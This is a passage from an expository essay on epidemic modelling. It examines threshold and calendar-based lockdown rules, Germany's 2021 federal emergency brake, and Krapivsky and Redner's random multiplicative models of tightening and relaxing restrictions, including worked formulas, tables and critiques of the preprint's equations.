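Waiting longer before lifting the restrictions also reduced the total time under them. In a mild epidemic where the restrictions kept the whole town at home, adults spent an average of 29 days at home with the zero threshold, and 43 days if the restrictions lasted until the last patient had recovered or died. Looser thresholds often led to more days at home than this because the restrictions had to return so many times.

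The exponential formulas don't capture this benefit because an exponential decline never reaches zero. A real outbreak with only a few cases can die out, which ends the cycle. But the benefit disappeared when few people complied. In a severe epidemic where the whole town was supposed to stay home and compliance was 50 percent, about half the residents caught influenza under either threshold, and the stricter one required 86 days of restrictions instead of 71. A country with a steady flow of infected travellers would also find it hard to stay at zero cases.

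The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *How long should a lockdown-relaxation cycle last?*, reached a similar preference for low thresholds by another route. He examined the rule in Report 9 with the same exponential growth and decline as above, but without a delay. The average count is then

$$\frac{H_{on} - H_{off}}{\ln(H_{on}/H_{off})},$$

which is 72 for thresholds of 100 and 50. Halving both thresholds halves the average to 36, while the share of time under restrictions stays at g/(g + d). A government therefore reduces illness at no extra cost by choosing lower thresholds, until the restrictions do far more damage than the disease. Gowers regarded this as an argument against the whole scheme, because at such low levels widespread testing and quarantine would probably do less harm than a national lockdown.

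Gowers also concluded that cycles should be short. If the off-threshold stays at 50 and the on-threshold drops from 100 to 60, the average count falls from 72 to 55. Taken literally, the formula implies that two days of lockdown and one of relaxation are better than six weeks of lockdown and three of relaxation. He did not trust it for cycles of a few days, because growth does not turn into decline overnight, so he recommended short cycles only "within reason".

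The argument for short cycles also depends on keeping the off-threshold fixed. If the on-threshold stays at 100 and the off-threshold drops from 50 to 10, the average count falls from 72 to 39, even though the cycle becomes more than three times as long. This fits the influenza results, in which the town did best by waiting until cases had almost disappeared before lifting restrictions.

With a delay, a government that reacts to case counts cannot make the cycles very short. In the worked example, the cycle would last 63 days even if the two thresholds were the same.

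### Switching by the calendar

Bin, Cheung and colleagues (2021), in *Post-lockdown abatement of COVID-19 by fast periodic switching*, proposed to avoid this limit by starting and ending lockdowns on fixed dates. A country might open for one day and lock down for six every week, whatever the latest count. They argued that delays, measurement errors and exponential growth make it very difficult to time a lockdown from data. Businesses also cannot plan for lockdowns when nobody knows their dates or length.

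Rapid switching makes the epidemic behave almost as if R were constant at the weighted average of its two values. Bin and colleagues proved that the gap between the real and the averaged epidemic shrinks at least in proportion to the length of the switching period. In their example, based on a model fitted to the outbreak in Lombardy, R is 2.404 on open days and 0.420 in lockdown. With one open day a week, the average is

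$$\frac{2.404 + 6 \times 0.420}{7} \approx 0.70,$$

although the paper prints 0.734. Either value is well below 1, so the epidemic dies out. Two open days give an average of about 0.99 and three give 1.27, at which point cases grow.

Under a fixed calendar, everyone knows when the next lockdown will start, whereas a threshold rule leaves the dates uncertain. But a threshold rule makes the level of the epidemic fairly predictable, because restrictions respond to case counts and keep them within a band. A fixed calendar lacks this feedback. If R on open days were 3 instead of 2.4, the average R with two open days would be 1.16, and cases would keep growing with no threshold to stop them.

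Bin and colleagues dealt with this by adding a slow correction. Their policy starts close to a full lockdown, compares infections, hospital admissions or deaths over successive periods, and then adds or removes one open day at a time. The restrictions still depend on data, but averaging makes each decision less sensitive to errors in the latest count.

In *Modelling COVID-19 contagion*, Cont, Kotlicki and Xu (2021) modelled 133 regions in England and found that policies that reacted to daily reported cases gave better health outcomes than policies with a fixed plan. They measured the burden of each policy by how much social contact it prevented. Triggers based on regional cases were more efficient than national ones and reduced deaths by an average of 20,000. Regional triggers can respond to a local outbreak without restricting the rest of the country, but forecasters then have to predict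 the timing of many separate cycles.

### Germany's federal emergency brake

In April 2021, Germany wrote a threshold rule, the *Bundesnotbremse*, into federal law. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2021), the research service of the German parliament, lawmakers acted because the federal states had not consistently applied an emergency brake they had agreed with the federal government. The rule applied in each district without any further decision by the state.

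*Antrag auf abstrakte Normenkontrolle beim Bundesverfassungsgericht* (Brandner, Jacobi and colleagues, 2021), a parliamentary motion to challenge the law in court, quotes the law in full. If the number of new infections per 100,000 residents over seven days exceeded 100 on three consecutive days, restrictions began two days after the third. A household could then meet only one other person, not counting that person's young children, and most people had to stay at home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. Restaurants and leisure facilities closed, with exceptions such as takeaway food.

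Further restrictions applied at higher thresholds. Above 100, non-essential shops could admit customers only by appointment and with a negative test, and above 150 they could only hand over goods ordered in advance. Schools had to alternate between classroom and remote teaching above 100 and close their classrooms above 165, with possible exceptions for final-year classes and special schools.

The main restrictions ended two days after the fifth consecutive working day with the indicator below 100. Sundays and public holidays neither counted towards the five days nor interrupted them. The law thus used the same threshold for starting and ending restrictions and separated the two decisions by waiting times. Restrictions began four days after the first reading above 100 and usually ended six or seven days after the first reading below it. At the growth and decline rates of the worked example,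 the indicator would reach about 149 before restrictions began and fall to about 74 before they ended. The delay between infection and reporting would widen this range further.

The rule was in force for just under ten weeks, from 23 April to 30 June 2021. This is shorter than a single cycle in the worked example, so districts had little time to go through repeated rounds of restrictions.

In *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´*, Schuppert, Polotzek and colleagues (2021) compared infections in the 16 federal states before and after 24 April. Cases had grown at very different rates in March and slowed unevenly around Easter. After 24 April they fell steeply, and at similar rates, in almost every state. Hamburg was the exception. Its trend did not change significantly, but it had introduced strict contact limits and a curfew three weeks earlier. Before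 the federal rule, growth had also been slower in states with stricter contact limits.

This pattern suggests that the restrictions helped, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much. Growth had started to slow about three weeks before the law took effect, and the law applied to all the states at once, so there was no comparable group without it. Schuppert and colleagues argued that vaccination could not explain the whole decline, because cases also fell among people aged 15 to 59, few of whom had been vaccinated. They also doubted that the season mattered much, because April and May were unusually cold.

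Testing is another possible explanation. People in Germany had been entitled to rapid tests since 8 March. *Starker Effekt von Schnelltests (Strong effect of rapid tests)* (2023) models how changes in contact and in the detection of infections affected the third wave in four states. It finds that testing had a strong effect, but in Thuringia, where the detection rate stayed low, it finds that the emergency brake had an effect.

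## A multiplicative model in which restrictions only tighten

Threshold rules keep an epidemic within a band because restrictions return whenever cases rise. Krapivsky and Redner's model has no such correction. In its simpler version, called systematic mitigation, a government keeps tightening restrictions from the time it detects an outbreak until R reaches 1. (A second version also lets restrictions relax.) The only uncertainty is how much each round of tightening achieves. This uncertainty is small, but it makes the number of infections vary by a factor of thousands.

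### How R falls in the model

In each period, R is multiplied by a random factor r:

$$R_k = r_k R_{k-1} = r_k r_{k-1}\cdots r_1 R_0.$$

In the main example, R0 is 2.5 and each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1. R therefore falls by up to 10 percent per period, and by 5 percent on average. Krapivsky and Redner make the decline gradual because they assume competing social forces prevent a society from reducing R all at once.

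Chance enters the model only through these factors. The first infected person infects exactly 2.5 others, each of whom infects R₁ others, and so on. An outbreak therefore cannot die out by chance at the start. The model also assumes that infections remain a small share of the population, so there are always enough people left to infect.

If every factor were 0.95, R would reach 1 after

$$k = \frac{\ln(1/2.5)}{\ln 0.95} \approx 17.9$$

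periods, or about four months if a period lasts 6.5 days. Krapivsky and Redner ran the model 5 million times with random factors. Most epidemics lasted close to 18 periods, the shortest lasted 11 and the longest more than 30. The most probable number of infections was about 10,000, but the total could be as low as a few thousand or higher than 10 million.

### Why size varies more than duration

An epidemic's duration depends on the factors' total reduction of R, which is the same in any order. With about 18 factors, strong and weak reductions largely cancel out. The average of 18 factors has a standard deviation of only about 0.007, so few epidemics end much earlier or later than expected.

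The number of infections also depends on when the strong reductions come. Suppose all factors are 0.95 except the first. If the first factor is 1 instead of 0.9, R is 11 percent higher in each of the next 17 periods, and six times as many people catch the disease in the 18th period. If the 17th factor is the exception instead, raising it from 0.9 to 1 increases infections in the 18th period by only 11 percent. In both cases the epidemic lasts two periods longer.

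Krapivsky and Redner give no formula for the size of the epidemic, but their assumptions lead to one. The formula and the figures calculated from it below are not in their paper. Let δ = −ln⟨r⟩, where ⟨r⟩ is the average factor, and suppose that R falls at exactly this average pace. New infections in period m are the product of all the values of R so far:

$$N_m = R_0R_1\cdots R_{m-1}, \qquad \ln N_m = m\ln R_0 - \frac{\delta\, m(m-1)}{2}.$$

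They stop growing when R reaches 1, which happens after about (ln R0)/δ periods. Putting this value of m into the equation gives the peak:

$$\ln N_{peak} \approx \frac{(\ln R_0)^2}{2\delta} + \frac{\ln R_0}{2}.$$

The first term is the area of the triangle under the line on a graph of ln R against time. The line starts at ln R0 and slopes down to zero. The base of the triangle is the duration of the epidemic, and its area is roughly the logarithm of the peak. A moderate change in the slope changes the area moderately, but it can change the number of infections greatly, because that number is the exponential of the area.

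For R0 = 2.5 and an average factor of 0.95, the formula gives a natural log of 8.18 + 0.46 = 8.64, or about 5,700 new infections in the peak period. If the factors happen to average 0.94, the epidemic lasts 15 periods and peaks at 1,400. If they average 0.96, it lasts 22 periods and peaks at 46,000. The second epidemic lasts about 50% longer and its peak is 33 times as high, although both averages are within about one and a half standard deviations of the expected 0.95.

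The peak is also very sensitive to R0, because its formula contains the square of R0's logarithm. If R0 is 3 instead of 2.5, the duration increases from 18 periods to 21, but the peak increases 39-fold, to about 220,000. A forecaster who misjudges R0 by a fifth could therefore predict fairly accurately when the epidemic will turn but greatly misjudge how many people it will infect.

### Halving the pace of tightening

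If restrictions tighten half as fast, the duration doubles. The first term of the formula also doubles, and doubling a number's logarithm squares the number, so the peak is roughly squared.

In Krapivsky and Redner's second example, the factors lie between 0.95 and 1, so R falls by an average of 2.5 percent per period instead of 5 percent. As a check, the table compares total infections in their simulations with the total calculated for an epidemic in which every factor equals the average.

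| | Factors from 0.9 to 1 | Factors from 0.95 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable duration, simulated | 18 periods | 36 periods |
| Range of durations, simulated | 11 to over 30 | 22 to 55 |
| Total infections at the average pace, calculated | 32,000 | 220 million |
| Most probable total, simulated | 10,000 | 70 million |
| Range of totals, simulated | A few thousand to over 10 million | 100,000 to 1 trillion |

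The most probable total is 7,000 times larger in the second example than in the first, and the calculated total is about 6,800 times larger. In both examples the most probable total is about a third of the calculated one, as expected for a distribution with a long upper tail, whose most common value lies below its middle.

Rare epidemics in that tail also make the mean a poor summary. Clark University's *Random multiplicative processes* (2009), which draws on a tutorial by Redner, explains that averages in such simulations fluctuate greatly until there are enough trials to sample the rare events properly. A country has only one epidemic at a time, so its outcome may be far from even an accurate mean.

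### What the simulated range depends on

A trillion infections is more than a hundred times the world's population, and Krapivsky and Redner acknowledge that a finite population would set the upper limit. In a country of 50 million people, immunity would slow the epidemic long before it reached even the most probable total in the second example, so the upper end of the real range would be lower.

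Their definition of the end of an epidemic is harder to accept. They stop counting infections when R reaches 1, arguing that later infections decline exponentially and add a negligible number. But R = 1 is the peak, and many infections follow it, as in the SIR model. If restrictions keep tightening by 5 percent per period after the peak, another 31,000 people catch the disease, almost as many as before it. If the government stops tightening as soon as R falls below 1, R stays at 0.993 in the average case and about 800,000 people catch the disease after the peak. An extra 31,000 infections is minor beside a range of several thousandfold, but an extra 800,000 is not, and that number depends on when the government stops tightening, which the model leaves out.

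The results also depend on the assumption that the factors are independent. A weak reduction in one period then doesn't make another more likely, so weak and strong reductions tend to average out. Real governments, however, may be cautious or lax for months. If the factor were 0.92 throughout one epidemic and 0.98 throughout another, the first would last 11 periods and peak at about 240 new infections, while the second would last 45 periods and, without immunity, peak at 1.7 billion.

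When a sudden lockdown takes R far below 1, as it did in the model of Lombardy's outbreak, there is no long series of small reductions in which errors can accumulate. The size of the epidemic then depends mainly on how soon the lockdown starts.

### An error in the formula for total infections

The 2023 preprint defines the total number of infections, in its equation 3, as

$$I = R_0 + R_1 + R_2 + \cdots + R_k.$$

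The reported results cannot come from this sum. The simulated totals run from thousands to millions, but at the average pace the values of R add up to about 30 over 18 periods. Even over 40 periods, the sum could not exceed 100, because no value of R is above 2.5.

To get the number of new infections, each value of R has to be multiplied by the number of people infected in the period before, which gives

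$$I = R_0 + R_0R_1 + R_0R_1R_2 + \cdots$$

At the average pace, this sum gives the 32,000 in the table. It also reproduces the 7,000-fold difference between the two examples, so the simulations almost certainly used it, and the mistake is probably only in the printed equation. The main results still hold, but the mathematical appendix analyses the sum as printed, so its conclusions do not directly describe the number of infections.

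### Kesten variables

The appendix divides equation 3 by R0 and lets the sum continue for ever:

$$K = 1 + r_1 + r_1r_2 + r_1r_2r_3 + \cdots$$

A sum of this form is called a Kesten variable, after Harry Kesten. Insurance mathematicians call it a perpetuity, because it gives the present value of an endless series of payments of 1 when each r is the discount for one more year. Everything after the first term is r₁ times another sum of the same kind, so K has the same distribution as 1 + rK. Krapivsky and Redner use this property to work out how likely very large values of K are.

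If the factors are uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of a large K falls roughly as fast as 1/Γ(K), which is faster than exponential decay. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to all positive numbers, and 1/Γ(K) drops from 1/24 at K = 5 to 1/362,880 at K = 10.

The factors in the epidemic model are between 0.9 and 1, and the tail of K depends on how they are distributed close to 1. If every factor were at most 0.98, for example, K could never exceed 50. *Perpetuities with thin tails, revisited* (Hitczenko and Wesołowski, 2009) describes a result by Goldie and Grübel that covers any distribution resembling the uniform one close to 1, including the uniform distribution from 0.9 to 1. For K to reach a large value x, about x factors in a row have to be so close to 1 that their product hardly shrinks. Each factor has a chance of roughly 1/x of being that close, so the chance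 that all of them are is about (1/x)^x.

The tail changes completely if some factors can be greater than 1, meaning that R sometimes rises. As long as the average of ln r is negative, K still has a stable distribution, but the probability of a large value now follows a power law:

$$P(K) \sim K^{-\beta}.$$

If the factors are spread symmetrically around 1, β is 2. Doubling a large threshold then only halves the chance that K exceeds it, and the mean of K is infinite. Krapivsky and Redner conclude that an epidemic of this kind would infect a finite fraction of the population, however large the population is.

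A power law can still make large values extremely rare. If the factors are uniform between 0.85 and 1.05, the condition for the exponent gives a β of about 45, so doubling the threshold reduces the chance of exceeding it by a factor of about 2⁴⁴. In practice, the chance of large values depends on how often R rises and by how much.

None of this applies directly to infections, as the simulations show. The largest of 5 million draws from an exponential distribution is typically about 15 times the mean, but the largest simulated epidemics were a thousand times the most probable size. A tail thinner than exponential could hardly produce epidemics that large. The chance that R stays above 1 for n periods does fall about as fast as 1/n!, but the number of infections grows exponentially with n. The chance of a very large epidemic therefore falls much more slowly with its size, only a little faster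 than a power law.

### Containment without random tightening

Krapivsky and Redner remark that a deterministic model behaves very differently, and refer to Bianconi and Krapivsky (2020), in *Epidemics with containment measures*. That model differs in more than its lack of chance, because the restrictions do not tighten over the course of the epidemic. Health authorities find and isolate infected people, so each person infects fewer others as time passes since their own infection. New infections at time t are

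$$n(t) = \lambda\sum_{t'=0}^{t-1}F(t-t')\,n(t'),$$

where λ is the infectivity without containment and F describes how it fades. Over the whole course of an infection, one person infects λ times the sum of all the values of F, and this number is R.

R is constant here, which leaves three possible outcomes. If R is above 1, infections grow exponentially, though containment slows the growth. If R is exactly 1, the total grows in proportion to time or more slowly. If R is below 1, the epidemic stops after a total of

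$$\frac{1}{1-R}$$

infections, including the first. The total is 10 for R = 0.9 and 100 for R = 0.99, so the outcome is still sensitive to R near the threshold. But the same λ and F always lead to the same epidemic. Krapivsky and Redner's model would be just as predictable if every factor were exactly 0.95.

Containment can also fail however low the infectivity is. If F declines as 1/τ or more slowly, where τ is the time since infection, the sum of its values is infinite and so is R. If F declines as 1/τ², containment succeeds when λ is below about 0.61. The result that R is infinite assumes an infinite population and people who can stay infectious indefinitely, so in practice it is mainly a warning about slow isolation.

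In *Critical time-dependent branching process modelling epidemic spreading with containment measures*, Sun, Kryven and Bianconi (2022) added chance to this model. Each infectious person infects a random number of others and recovers after a random time. The expected total for R below 1 is still 1/(1 − R). At R = 1, cases grow as a power of time with an exponent between 1 and 2, compared with at most 1 in the deterministic model. Chance therefore makes a difference when R is close to 1, which is where successful restrictions tend to leave an epidemic. The restrictions are not random in either of these models, but they are the only source of chance in Krapivsky and Redner's.

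### Steady tightening in real outbreaks

Epidemiologists had already used a model with steady tightening to project real outbreaks. The IDEA model (short for Incidence Decay and Exponential Adjustment) by Fisman, Hauck and colleagues (2013), in *An IDEA for Short Term Outbreak Projection*, puts new cases in generation t at

$$I_t = \left(\frac{R_0}{(1+d)^t}\right)^t.$$

The parameter d stands for everything that slows transmission, from public-health measures to people's own caution. Growth from one generation to the next shrinks by a constant factor of (1 + d)², so d ≈ 0.026 gives the 5 percent reduction in Krapivsky and Redner's first example. The logarithm of the peak is again (ln R0)²/(2δ), without the smaller second term.

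Fisman and colleagues tested the model on an H1N1 influenza outbreak in Nunavut, Canada, which had 950 cases over 27 generations. Its projections for the next generation were off by about 20 percent on average. Its projections of the whole outbreak were much less stable. With data from four generations, it projected a duration of 74 generations, and with data from six it projected 15. Durations vary little in Krapivsky and Redner's simulations because the average pace of tightening is fixed, but a forecaster in the middle of an outbreak has to estimate that pace from a few early counts.

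In *Early Epidemic Dynamics of the West African 2014 Ebola Outbreak*, Fisman, Khoo and colleagues (2014) fitted the same equation to the cases reported by August 2014. They estimated R0 at 1.78 and d at 0.009. They projected a total of more than 140,000 cases if control did not improve, but fewer than 10,000 if d rose to 0.014 in September.

Even rounding d affects these totals. The equation gives about 200,000 cases in all when d is exactly 0.009, but about 130,000 when d is 0.0094, which rounds to the same figure. Fisman and colleagues also refitted the model assuming that the first reported cases belonged to the seventh generation of the epidemic instead of the fifth. This gave an R0 of 1.70 and a d of 0.011. They did not consider these estimates markedly different from the original ones, but with them the equation gives only about 11,000 cases. They themselves warned that small changes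 in the parameters would lead to large differences in the final size.

If tightening continues at the same pace after the peak, new infections fall as fast as they rose, forming a symmetric bell curve. An early COVID-19 model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington assumed such a curve for deaths. According to *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, the epidemic in Wuhan had roughly this shape in February 2020. In several other places, deaths fell more slowly after the peak than projected, and the model underestimated total deaths. One likely reason is that few governments keep tightening restrictions once cases start to fall.

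## The same model when restrictions are also relaxed

Few governments keep tightening restrictions until an epidemic is over. In the second version of their model, Krapivsky and Redner therefore let restrictions loosen whenever R falls below 1. They call this vacillating mitigation. Under steady tightening, the size of the epidemic varies enormously but its duration does not. When restrictions also relax, both size and duration become very hard to predict.

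### The two rules

R still changes once per period, but the range of the random factor now depends on which side of 1 it is on:

$$R_{k+1} = \begin{cases} r\,R_k, & r \text{ uniform on } [a,\,1], & \text{if } R_k > 1 \\ s\,R_k, & s \text{ uniform on } [a,\,3-2a], & \text{if } R_k < 1. \end{cases}$$

With a = 0.9, the tightening factors lie between 0.9 and 1, as before, and the relaxation factors lie between 0.9 and 1.2. On average, tightening multiplies R by 0.95 and relaxation multiplies it by 1.05. Krapivsky and Redner set the upper limit for relaxation at 3 − 2a so that the average increase would equal the average decrease. They reasoned that a bias towards relaxation would keep R above 1 until the whole planet was infected, while a bias towards tightening would produce much the same epidemic as before.

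A third of the relaxation factors are below 1, so R sometimes keeps falling even when people relax restrictions. Krapivsky and Redner allow this because they think the epidemic would otherwise last forever. The modeled epidemic ends when a period brings fewer than one new infection.

### Ten periods by hand

An epidemic that starts at R = 2.5 goes through about 18 periods of tightening before the relaxation rule applies. The run below starts later, when R is 1.10 and there are 100 new infections per period. The factors are invented but lie within the permitted ranges. New infections in each period equal those of the period before multiplied by that period's R.

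| Period | R | New infections | Rule | Factor for the next R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 100 | Tighten | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 110 | Tighten | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 114 | Relax | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 108 | Relax | 1.15 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 98 | Tighten | 0.98 |
| 6 | 1.02 | 102 | Tighten | 0.91 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 103 | Relax | 1.04 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 96 | Relax | 1.18 |
| 9 | 1.14 | 92 | Tighten | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 105 | Tighten | 0.93 |

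R crosses 1 four times in ten periods, and in period 3 it falls further despite the relaxation. New infections end close to where they began, and this would be true for any starting number. If the run had started with 10,000 new infections, it would have ended at about 10,500. This is because the rules depend only on R, so they lead to the same restrictions at 10,000 infections per period as at 100.

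### What the simulations found

With a = 0.9, the most likely duration is about 400 periods, compared with 18 under steady tightening. The most likely number of infections is about 300,000, or 30 times as many as before, and the typical range is 10,000 to 100 million.

At five days per period, 400 periods are about five and a half years. Five days is a reasonable length for the original strain of the coronavirus. *Assessing changes in incubation period, serial interval, and generation time* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) pooled estimates from many studies and found an average of 4.8 days between the onset of symptoms in one patient and in the people that patient infected. The incubation period, from infection to symptoms, averaged 6.5 days, and 400 periods of that length would take about seven years. For the later Omicron BA.5 variant, the time between onsets was 2.4 days, so 400 periods would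 take about two years and seven months.

The comparison with 18 periods overstates the effect of relaxing restrictions, because those 18 periods cover steady tightening only up to the peak. If restrictions kept tightening at the same pace, new infections would take about another 18 periods to fall below one. Measured to that same end point, the epidemic lasts roughly 11 times as long when restrictions are also relaxed, rather than 22 times.

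The starting R0 for the four sample runs is also inconsistent: it is 2.5 in the text but 1 in the figure caption. The results fit 2.5 much better. The runs Krapivsky and Redner plot peak at roughly 2,000 to 6,000 new infections per period, and tightening restrictions at the average pace from an R0 of 2.5 leads to a peak of about 5,700. An outbreak that starts with one person and an R of 1 would usually end almost at once, since any fall in R would soon bring new infections below one.

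### Why the duration varies so much

Krapivsky and Redner do not explain the long and variable durations in detail. The explanation below is an interpretation of their rules, and the figures calculated from it are not in their paper.

On a logarithmic scale, each period adds ln R to the number of new infections, N:

$$\ln N_{k+1} = \ln N_k + \ln R_k.$$

The rules keep pushing R back towards 1, and therefore ln R towards zero, but they don't push the number of new infections, N, back towards any particular level. If R is 1.14 for one period instead of 1, new infections rise by 14 percent, and later values of R multiply this larger number. ln N therefore wanders like a random walk, with each step starting where the last one ended. The epidemic ends when ln N reaches zero, which means new infections have fallen to one.

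The first-passage time of a random walk is the time it takes to first reach a given point. Redner (2022), in *A First Look at First-Passage Processes*, explains that a walk with no upward or downward tendency is certain to reach zero eventually, but that the average time it takes is infinite. The average is infinite because the probability of first reaching zero at time t falls slowly, as t to the power −3/2 for long times. Doubling a long duration makes it less than three times as unlikely.

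In Krapivsky and Redner's simulations, by contrast, the probability of a very long epidemic falls exponentially with its duration. This suggests that the walk drifts slightly downward, and the rules do produce such a drift. A 5 percent rise does not quite undo a 5 percent fall, because 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975. In logarithms, the average tightening step is −0.052 and the average relaxation step is only +0.045. R therefore has to spend more periods below 1 than above it, with about 53 percent below. It can also go further below 1 than above, because it sometimes keeps falling during relaxation but can never exceed 1.2 after its first dip below 1. Calculated numerically from the rules, the average of ln R is about −0.013, so new infections in a typical run shrink by about 1.3 percent per period.

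Most of this drift comes from the relaxation steps that lower R. If the relaxation factors lay between 1 and 1.1, their average would still be 1.05 but the drift would almost vanish. The epidemic would still end eventually, contrary to Krapivsky and Redner's reasoning, but it might take much longer.

For a walk that starts at height L and drifts downwards by v per period, *Statistics of Infima and Stopping Times of Entropy Production* (2016) gives the probability density of the first-passage time:

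$$p(t) = \frac{L}{\sqrt{4\pi D t^3}}\; e^{-(L-vt)^2/4Dt}.$$

The variance of ln N grows by 2D per period, so D measures how quickly chance spreads the walks apart. The tightening phase leaves new infections at about 5,700, so L is 8.65. Under the rules, v is about 0.013 and 2D is about 0.042. With these values, the most likely time to reach zero is about 390 periods. Adding the 18 periods of initial tightening gives just over 400, which agrees with the simulations.

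The same formula implies that eight out of ten epidemics would last between about 300 and 1,200 periods, or 4 to 16 years at five days per period.

Chance also dominates the course of each epidemic. After 100 periods, the standard deviation of ln N is about 2, so runs commonly have eight times as many new infections as a typical run, or an eighth as many. Yet R usually stays within about 10 percent of 1, so a forecaster could predict it quite accurately for years ahead and still have little idea of the number of cases.

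### A small change in the relaxation rule

The drift is small, so a modest change in the assumptions can reverse it. If the largest relaxation factor were 1.25 instead of 1.2, new infections in a typical run would grow by about 1 percent per period instead of shrinking. In an unlimited population, many of these epidemics would never end.

Krapivsky and Redner anticipated this outcome when they ruled out a bias towards relaxation. But they had no data for the largest factor. They set it at 1.2 to make the average percentage changes symmetric, which does not mean that growth and decline balance. The figure of 400 periods depends on that choice, and a slightly different one could have given a much shorter epidemic or an endless one.

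### How the assumptions compare with real epidemics

Estimates of R provide a rough check on the random factors. In *Tracking R of COVID-19*, Arroyo-Marioli, Bullano and colleagues (2021) estimated R from the growth rate of infections. After a country had confirmed 100 cases, their estimate of R took 24 days to fall below 1 in China, 36 in Italy, 37 in Germany and 52 in the United States. In the model, R takes about 90 days to fall from 2.5 to 1 if a period lasts five days.

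Germany's R started at 2.86. If rounds of infection were seven days apart, as Arroyo-Marioli and colleagues assumed, R must have fallen by about 18 percent per round. In the model, it can't fall by more than 10 percent per round. The estimates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that the first response to COVID-19 was much faster than the response in the model. It was also partly voluntary, since most of the decline in people's movements in the 14 European countries that Arroyo-Marioli and colleagues studied came before lockdowns.

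The model also assumes that society knows at once whether R is above or below 1. Arroyo-Marioli and colleagues estimated R in the United States at 0.92 in early May 2020, the end of their data, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.66. An American government following the model's rules could not have told whether to tighten or relax restrictions. Reporting delays would make the decision even harder.

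The model also leaves out immunity, as it did under steady tightening. This matters less for the most probable outcome, since 300,000 infections would leave most people in a large country susceptible, but it makes the upper end of the range, 100 million, too high for most countries.

*Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)* (Manrubia and Zanette, 2021) includes immunity in a fuller model, which Krapivsky and Redner cite as a more sophisticated treatment of the same competition. The model simulates 10 million people, each with their own willingness to take risks. People become more cautious in proportion to the share of the population currently infected, and regain confidence each time they are exposed without catching the disease. This produces a series of waves, with more waves when people regain confidence faster. One example had three waves,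 and another, in which confidence returned four times as fast, had nine. R swings around 1, and its average over the epidemic gets closer to 1 as the number of waves increases. Estimates of R for several countries during COVID-19 also settled near 1 after the first few waves.

This supports Krapivsky and Redner's picture of R staying close to 1, but not the very different outcomes their model produces. In Manrubia and Zanette's model, the share of people who escape infection depends only weakly on how strongly people react and how quickly they relax. Each wave leaves fewer susceptible people, and the waves stop when too few remain. People also react to the number of infections rather than to R, so caution returns whenever infections are high.

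Real death tolls offer only a crude comparison with the simulations. Krapivsky and Redner plot daily COVID-19 deaths in six large countries and find that the curves, like those in their simulations, fluctuate strongly and differ greatly from one case to the next. But the total tolls range only from 2.6 deaths per 1,000 people in France to 3.5 in the United States. They are similar partly because these were the worst-hit countries with more than 60 million people. Yet even Peru, which had the highest reported rate in the world at 6.6 per 1,000, had only about seven times the world average of 0.9. In the simulations, the largest typical epidemic is 10,000 times the size of the smallest. The real tolls also depend on vaccines, age structure and the quality of reporting, so they can't be used to measure how much of the variation came from vacillating restrictions.

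### Whether any model could do better

Krapivsky and Redner write that their model has "little connection to the actual epidemiological and social processes" behind an epidemic, and that their work is no reason to ignore public-health measures. They acknowledge that some forecasting models were useful early in the pandemic. But they conclude that the unpredictability seems intrinsic to epidemics in which disease and social forces interact, and that "forecasting ambiguity is unavoidable".

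Their simulations clearly support the claim that projections with a fixed R will be wrong, and so would simulations of any model in which behaviour responds to the epidemic. In the run traced by hand, a projection that held R at its period 9 value of 1.14 would give 335 new infections ten periods later, even though the rules start lowering R immediately.

In the simulations, identical starting points can also lead to widely different outcomes under the assumed rules. The random walk explains this. But applying the result to real epidemics would require showing that restrictions respond to R with independent random errors, and that immunity and high case counts do little to limit the differences in outcomes.

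The simulations do not test the much stronger claim that no model could do better. They contain no competing forecasts and no measure of forecasting skill. Even in the simulated world, someone who knew the rules could publish an accurate probability distribution for the duration and predict the next few periods well from the latest values of R and N. No one could reduce the size of the errors after 100 periods, but only because the model draws its factors at random. In a real country, some of what looks like chance may have causes that a forecaster can observe, such as an election, a school holiday or a full hospital.

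Some evidence suggests that these reactions are partly predictable. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* compares forecasts with and without a behavioural response for several American states. Including behaviour improved forecasts most where seasonal changes in transmission could not explain the next wave, and less in Colorado, where they could. The paper also warns that behaviour adds uncertainty to long-term forecasts.

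Other research does find a limit that better knowledge cannot remove. Penn, Laydon and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic randomness in epidemic modelling beyond statistical uncertainty*, separate uncertainty about an epidemic's parameters from the randomness of who infects whom. Even when they assume perfect knowledge of the parameters, identical epidemics turn out very differently. For the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, their pessimistic scenario includes both early extinction and an epidemic more than six times as large as the real one. They add that this randomness matters less when R stays well above 1 for a long time, but that behaviour and interventions usually keep R near 1.

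This gives Krapivsky and Redner's conclusion some independent support, but that support depends on a source of chance that their model leaves out. In their model, 1.5 new infections per period can grow back into thousands, whereas in reality the last few infected people may infect nobody, which would end many of the long epidemics sooner. The support is also limited because a sixfold difference is much smaller than a 10,000-fold one.

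It is still difficult to measure how much of a real forecasting error is unavoidable. White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, distinguish errors caused by inadequate models from the limits of the data series itself. They score each series from 0 percent for pure noise to 100 percent for a perfectly regular wave. California's influenza admissions scored 19.5 percent in the 2021–2022 season and 41.6 percent in 2017–2018, and forecasts of influenza and COVID-19 admissions across the United States were generally more accurate where the score was higher. Some epidemics may therefore be inherently harder to predict than others. But the score measures regularity, and a forecaster who knew what the government was about to do could still predict an irregular series.

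## When the response to an epidemic narrows the range of outcomes and when it widens it

In Krapivsky and Redner's second model, infections drift because restrictions depend only on R, not on how many people are ill. In many other models, people become more careful as deaths or cases rise. If they respond promptly, the epidemic stays near one level, even if nobody knows R0 precisely. If they respond late or tire of being careful, the epidemic comes in waves whose dates are hard to predict.

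### A plateau maintained by caution

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, add caution to the SEIR model by dividing the rate of new infections by a term that grows with daily deaths:

$$\frac{\beta S I}{1 + (\delta/\delta_c)^k}.$$

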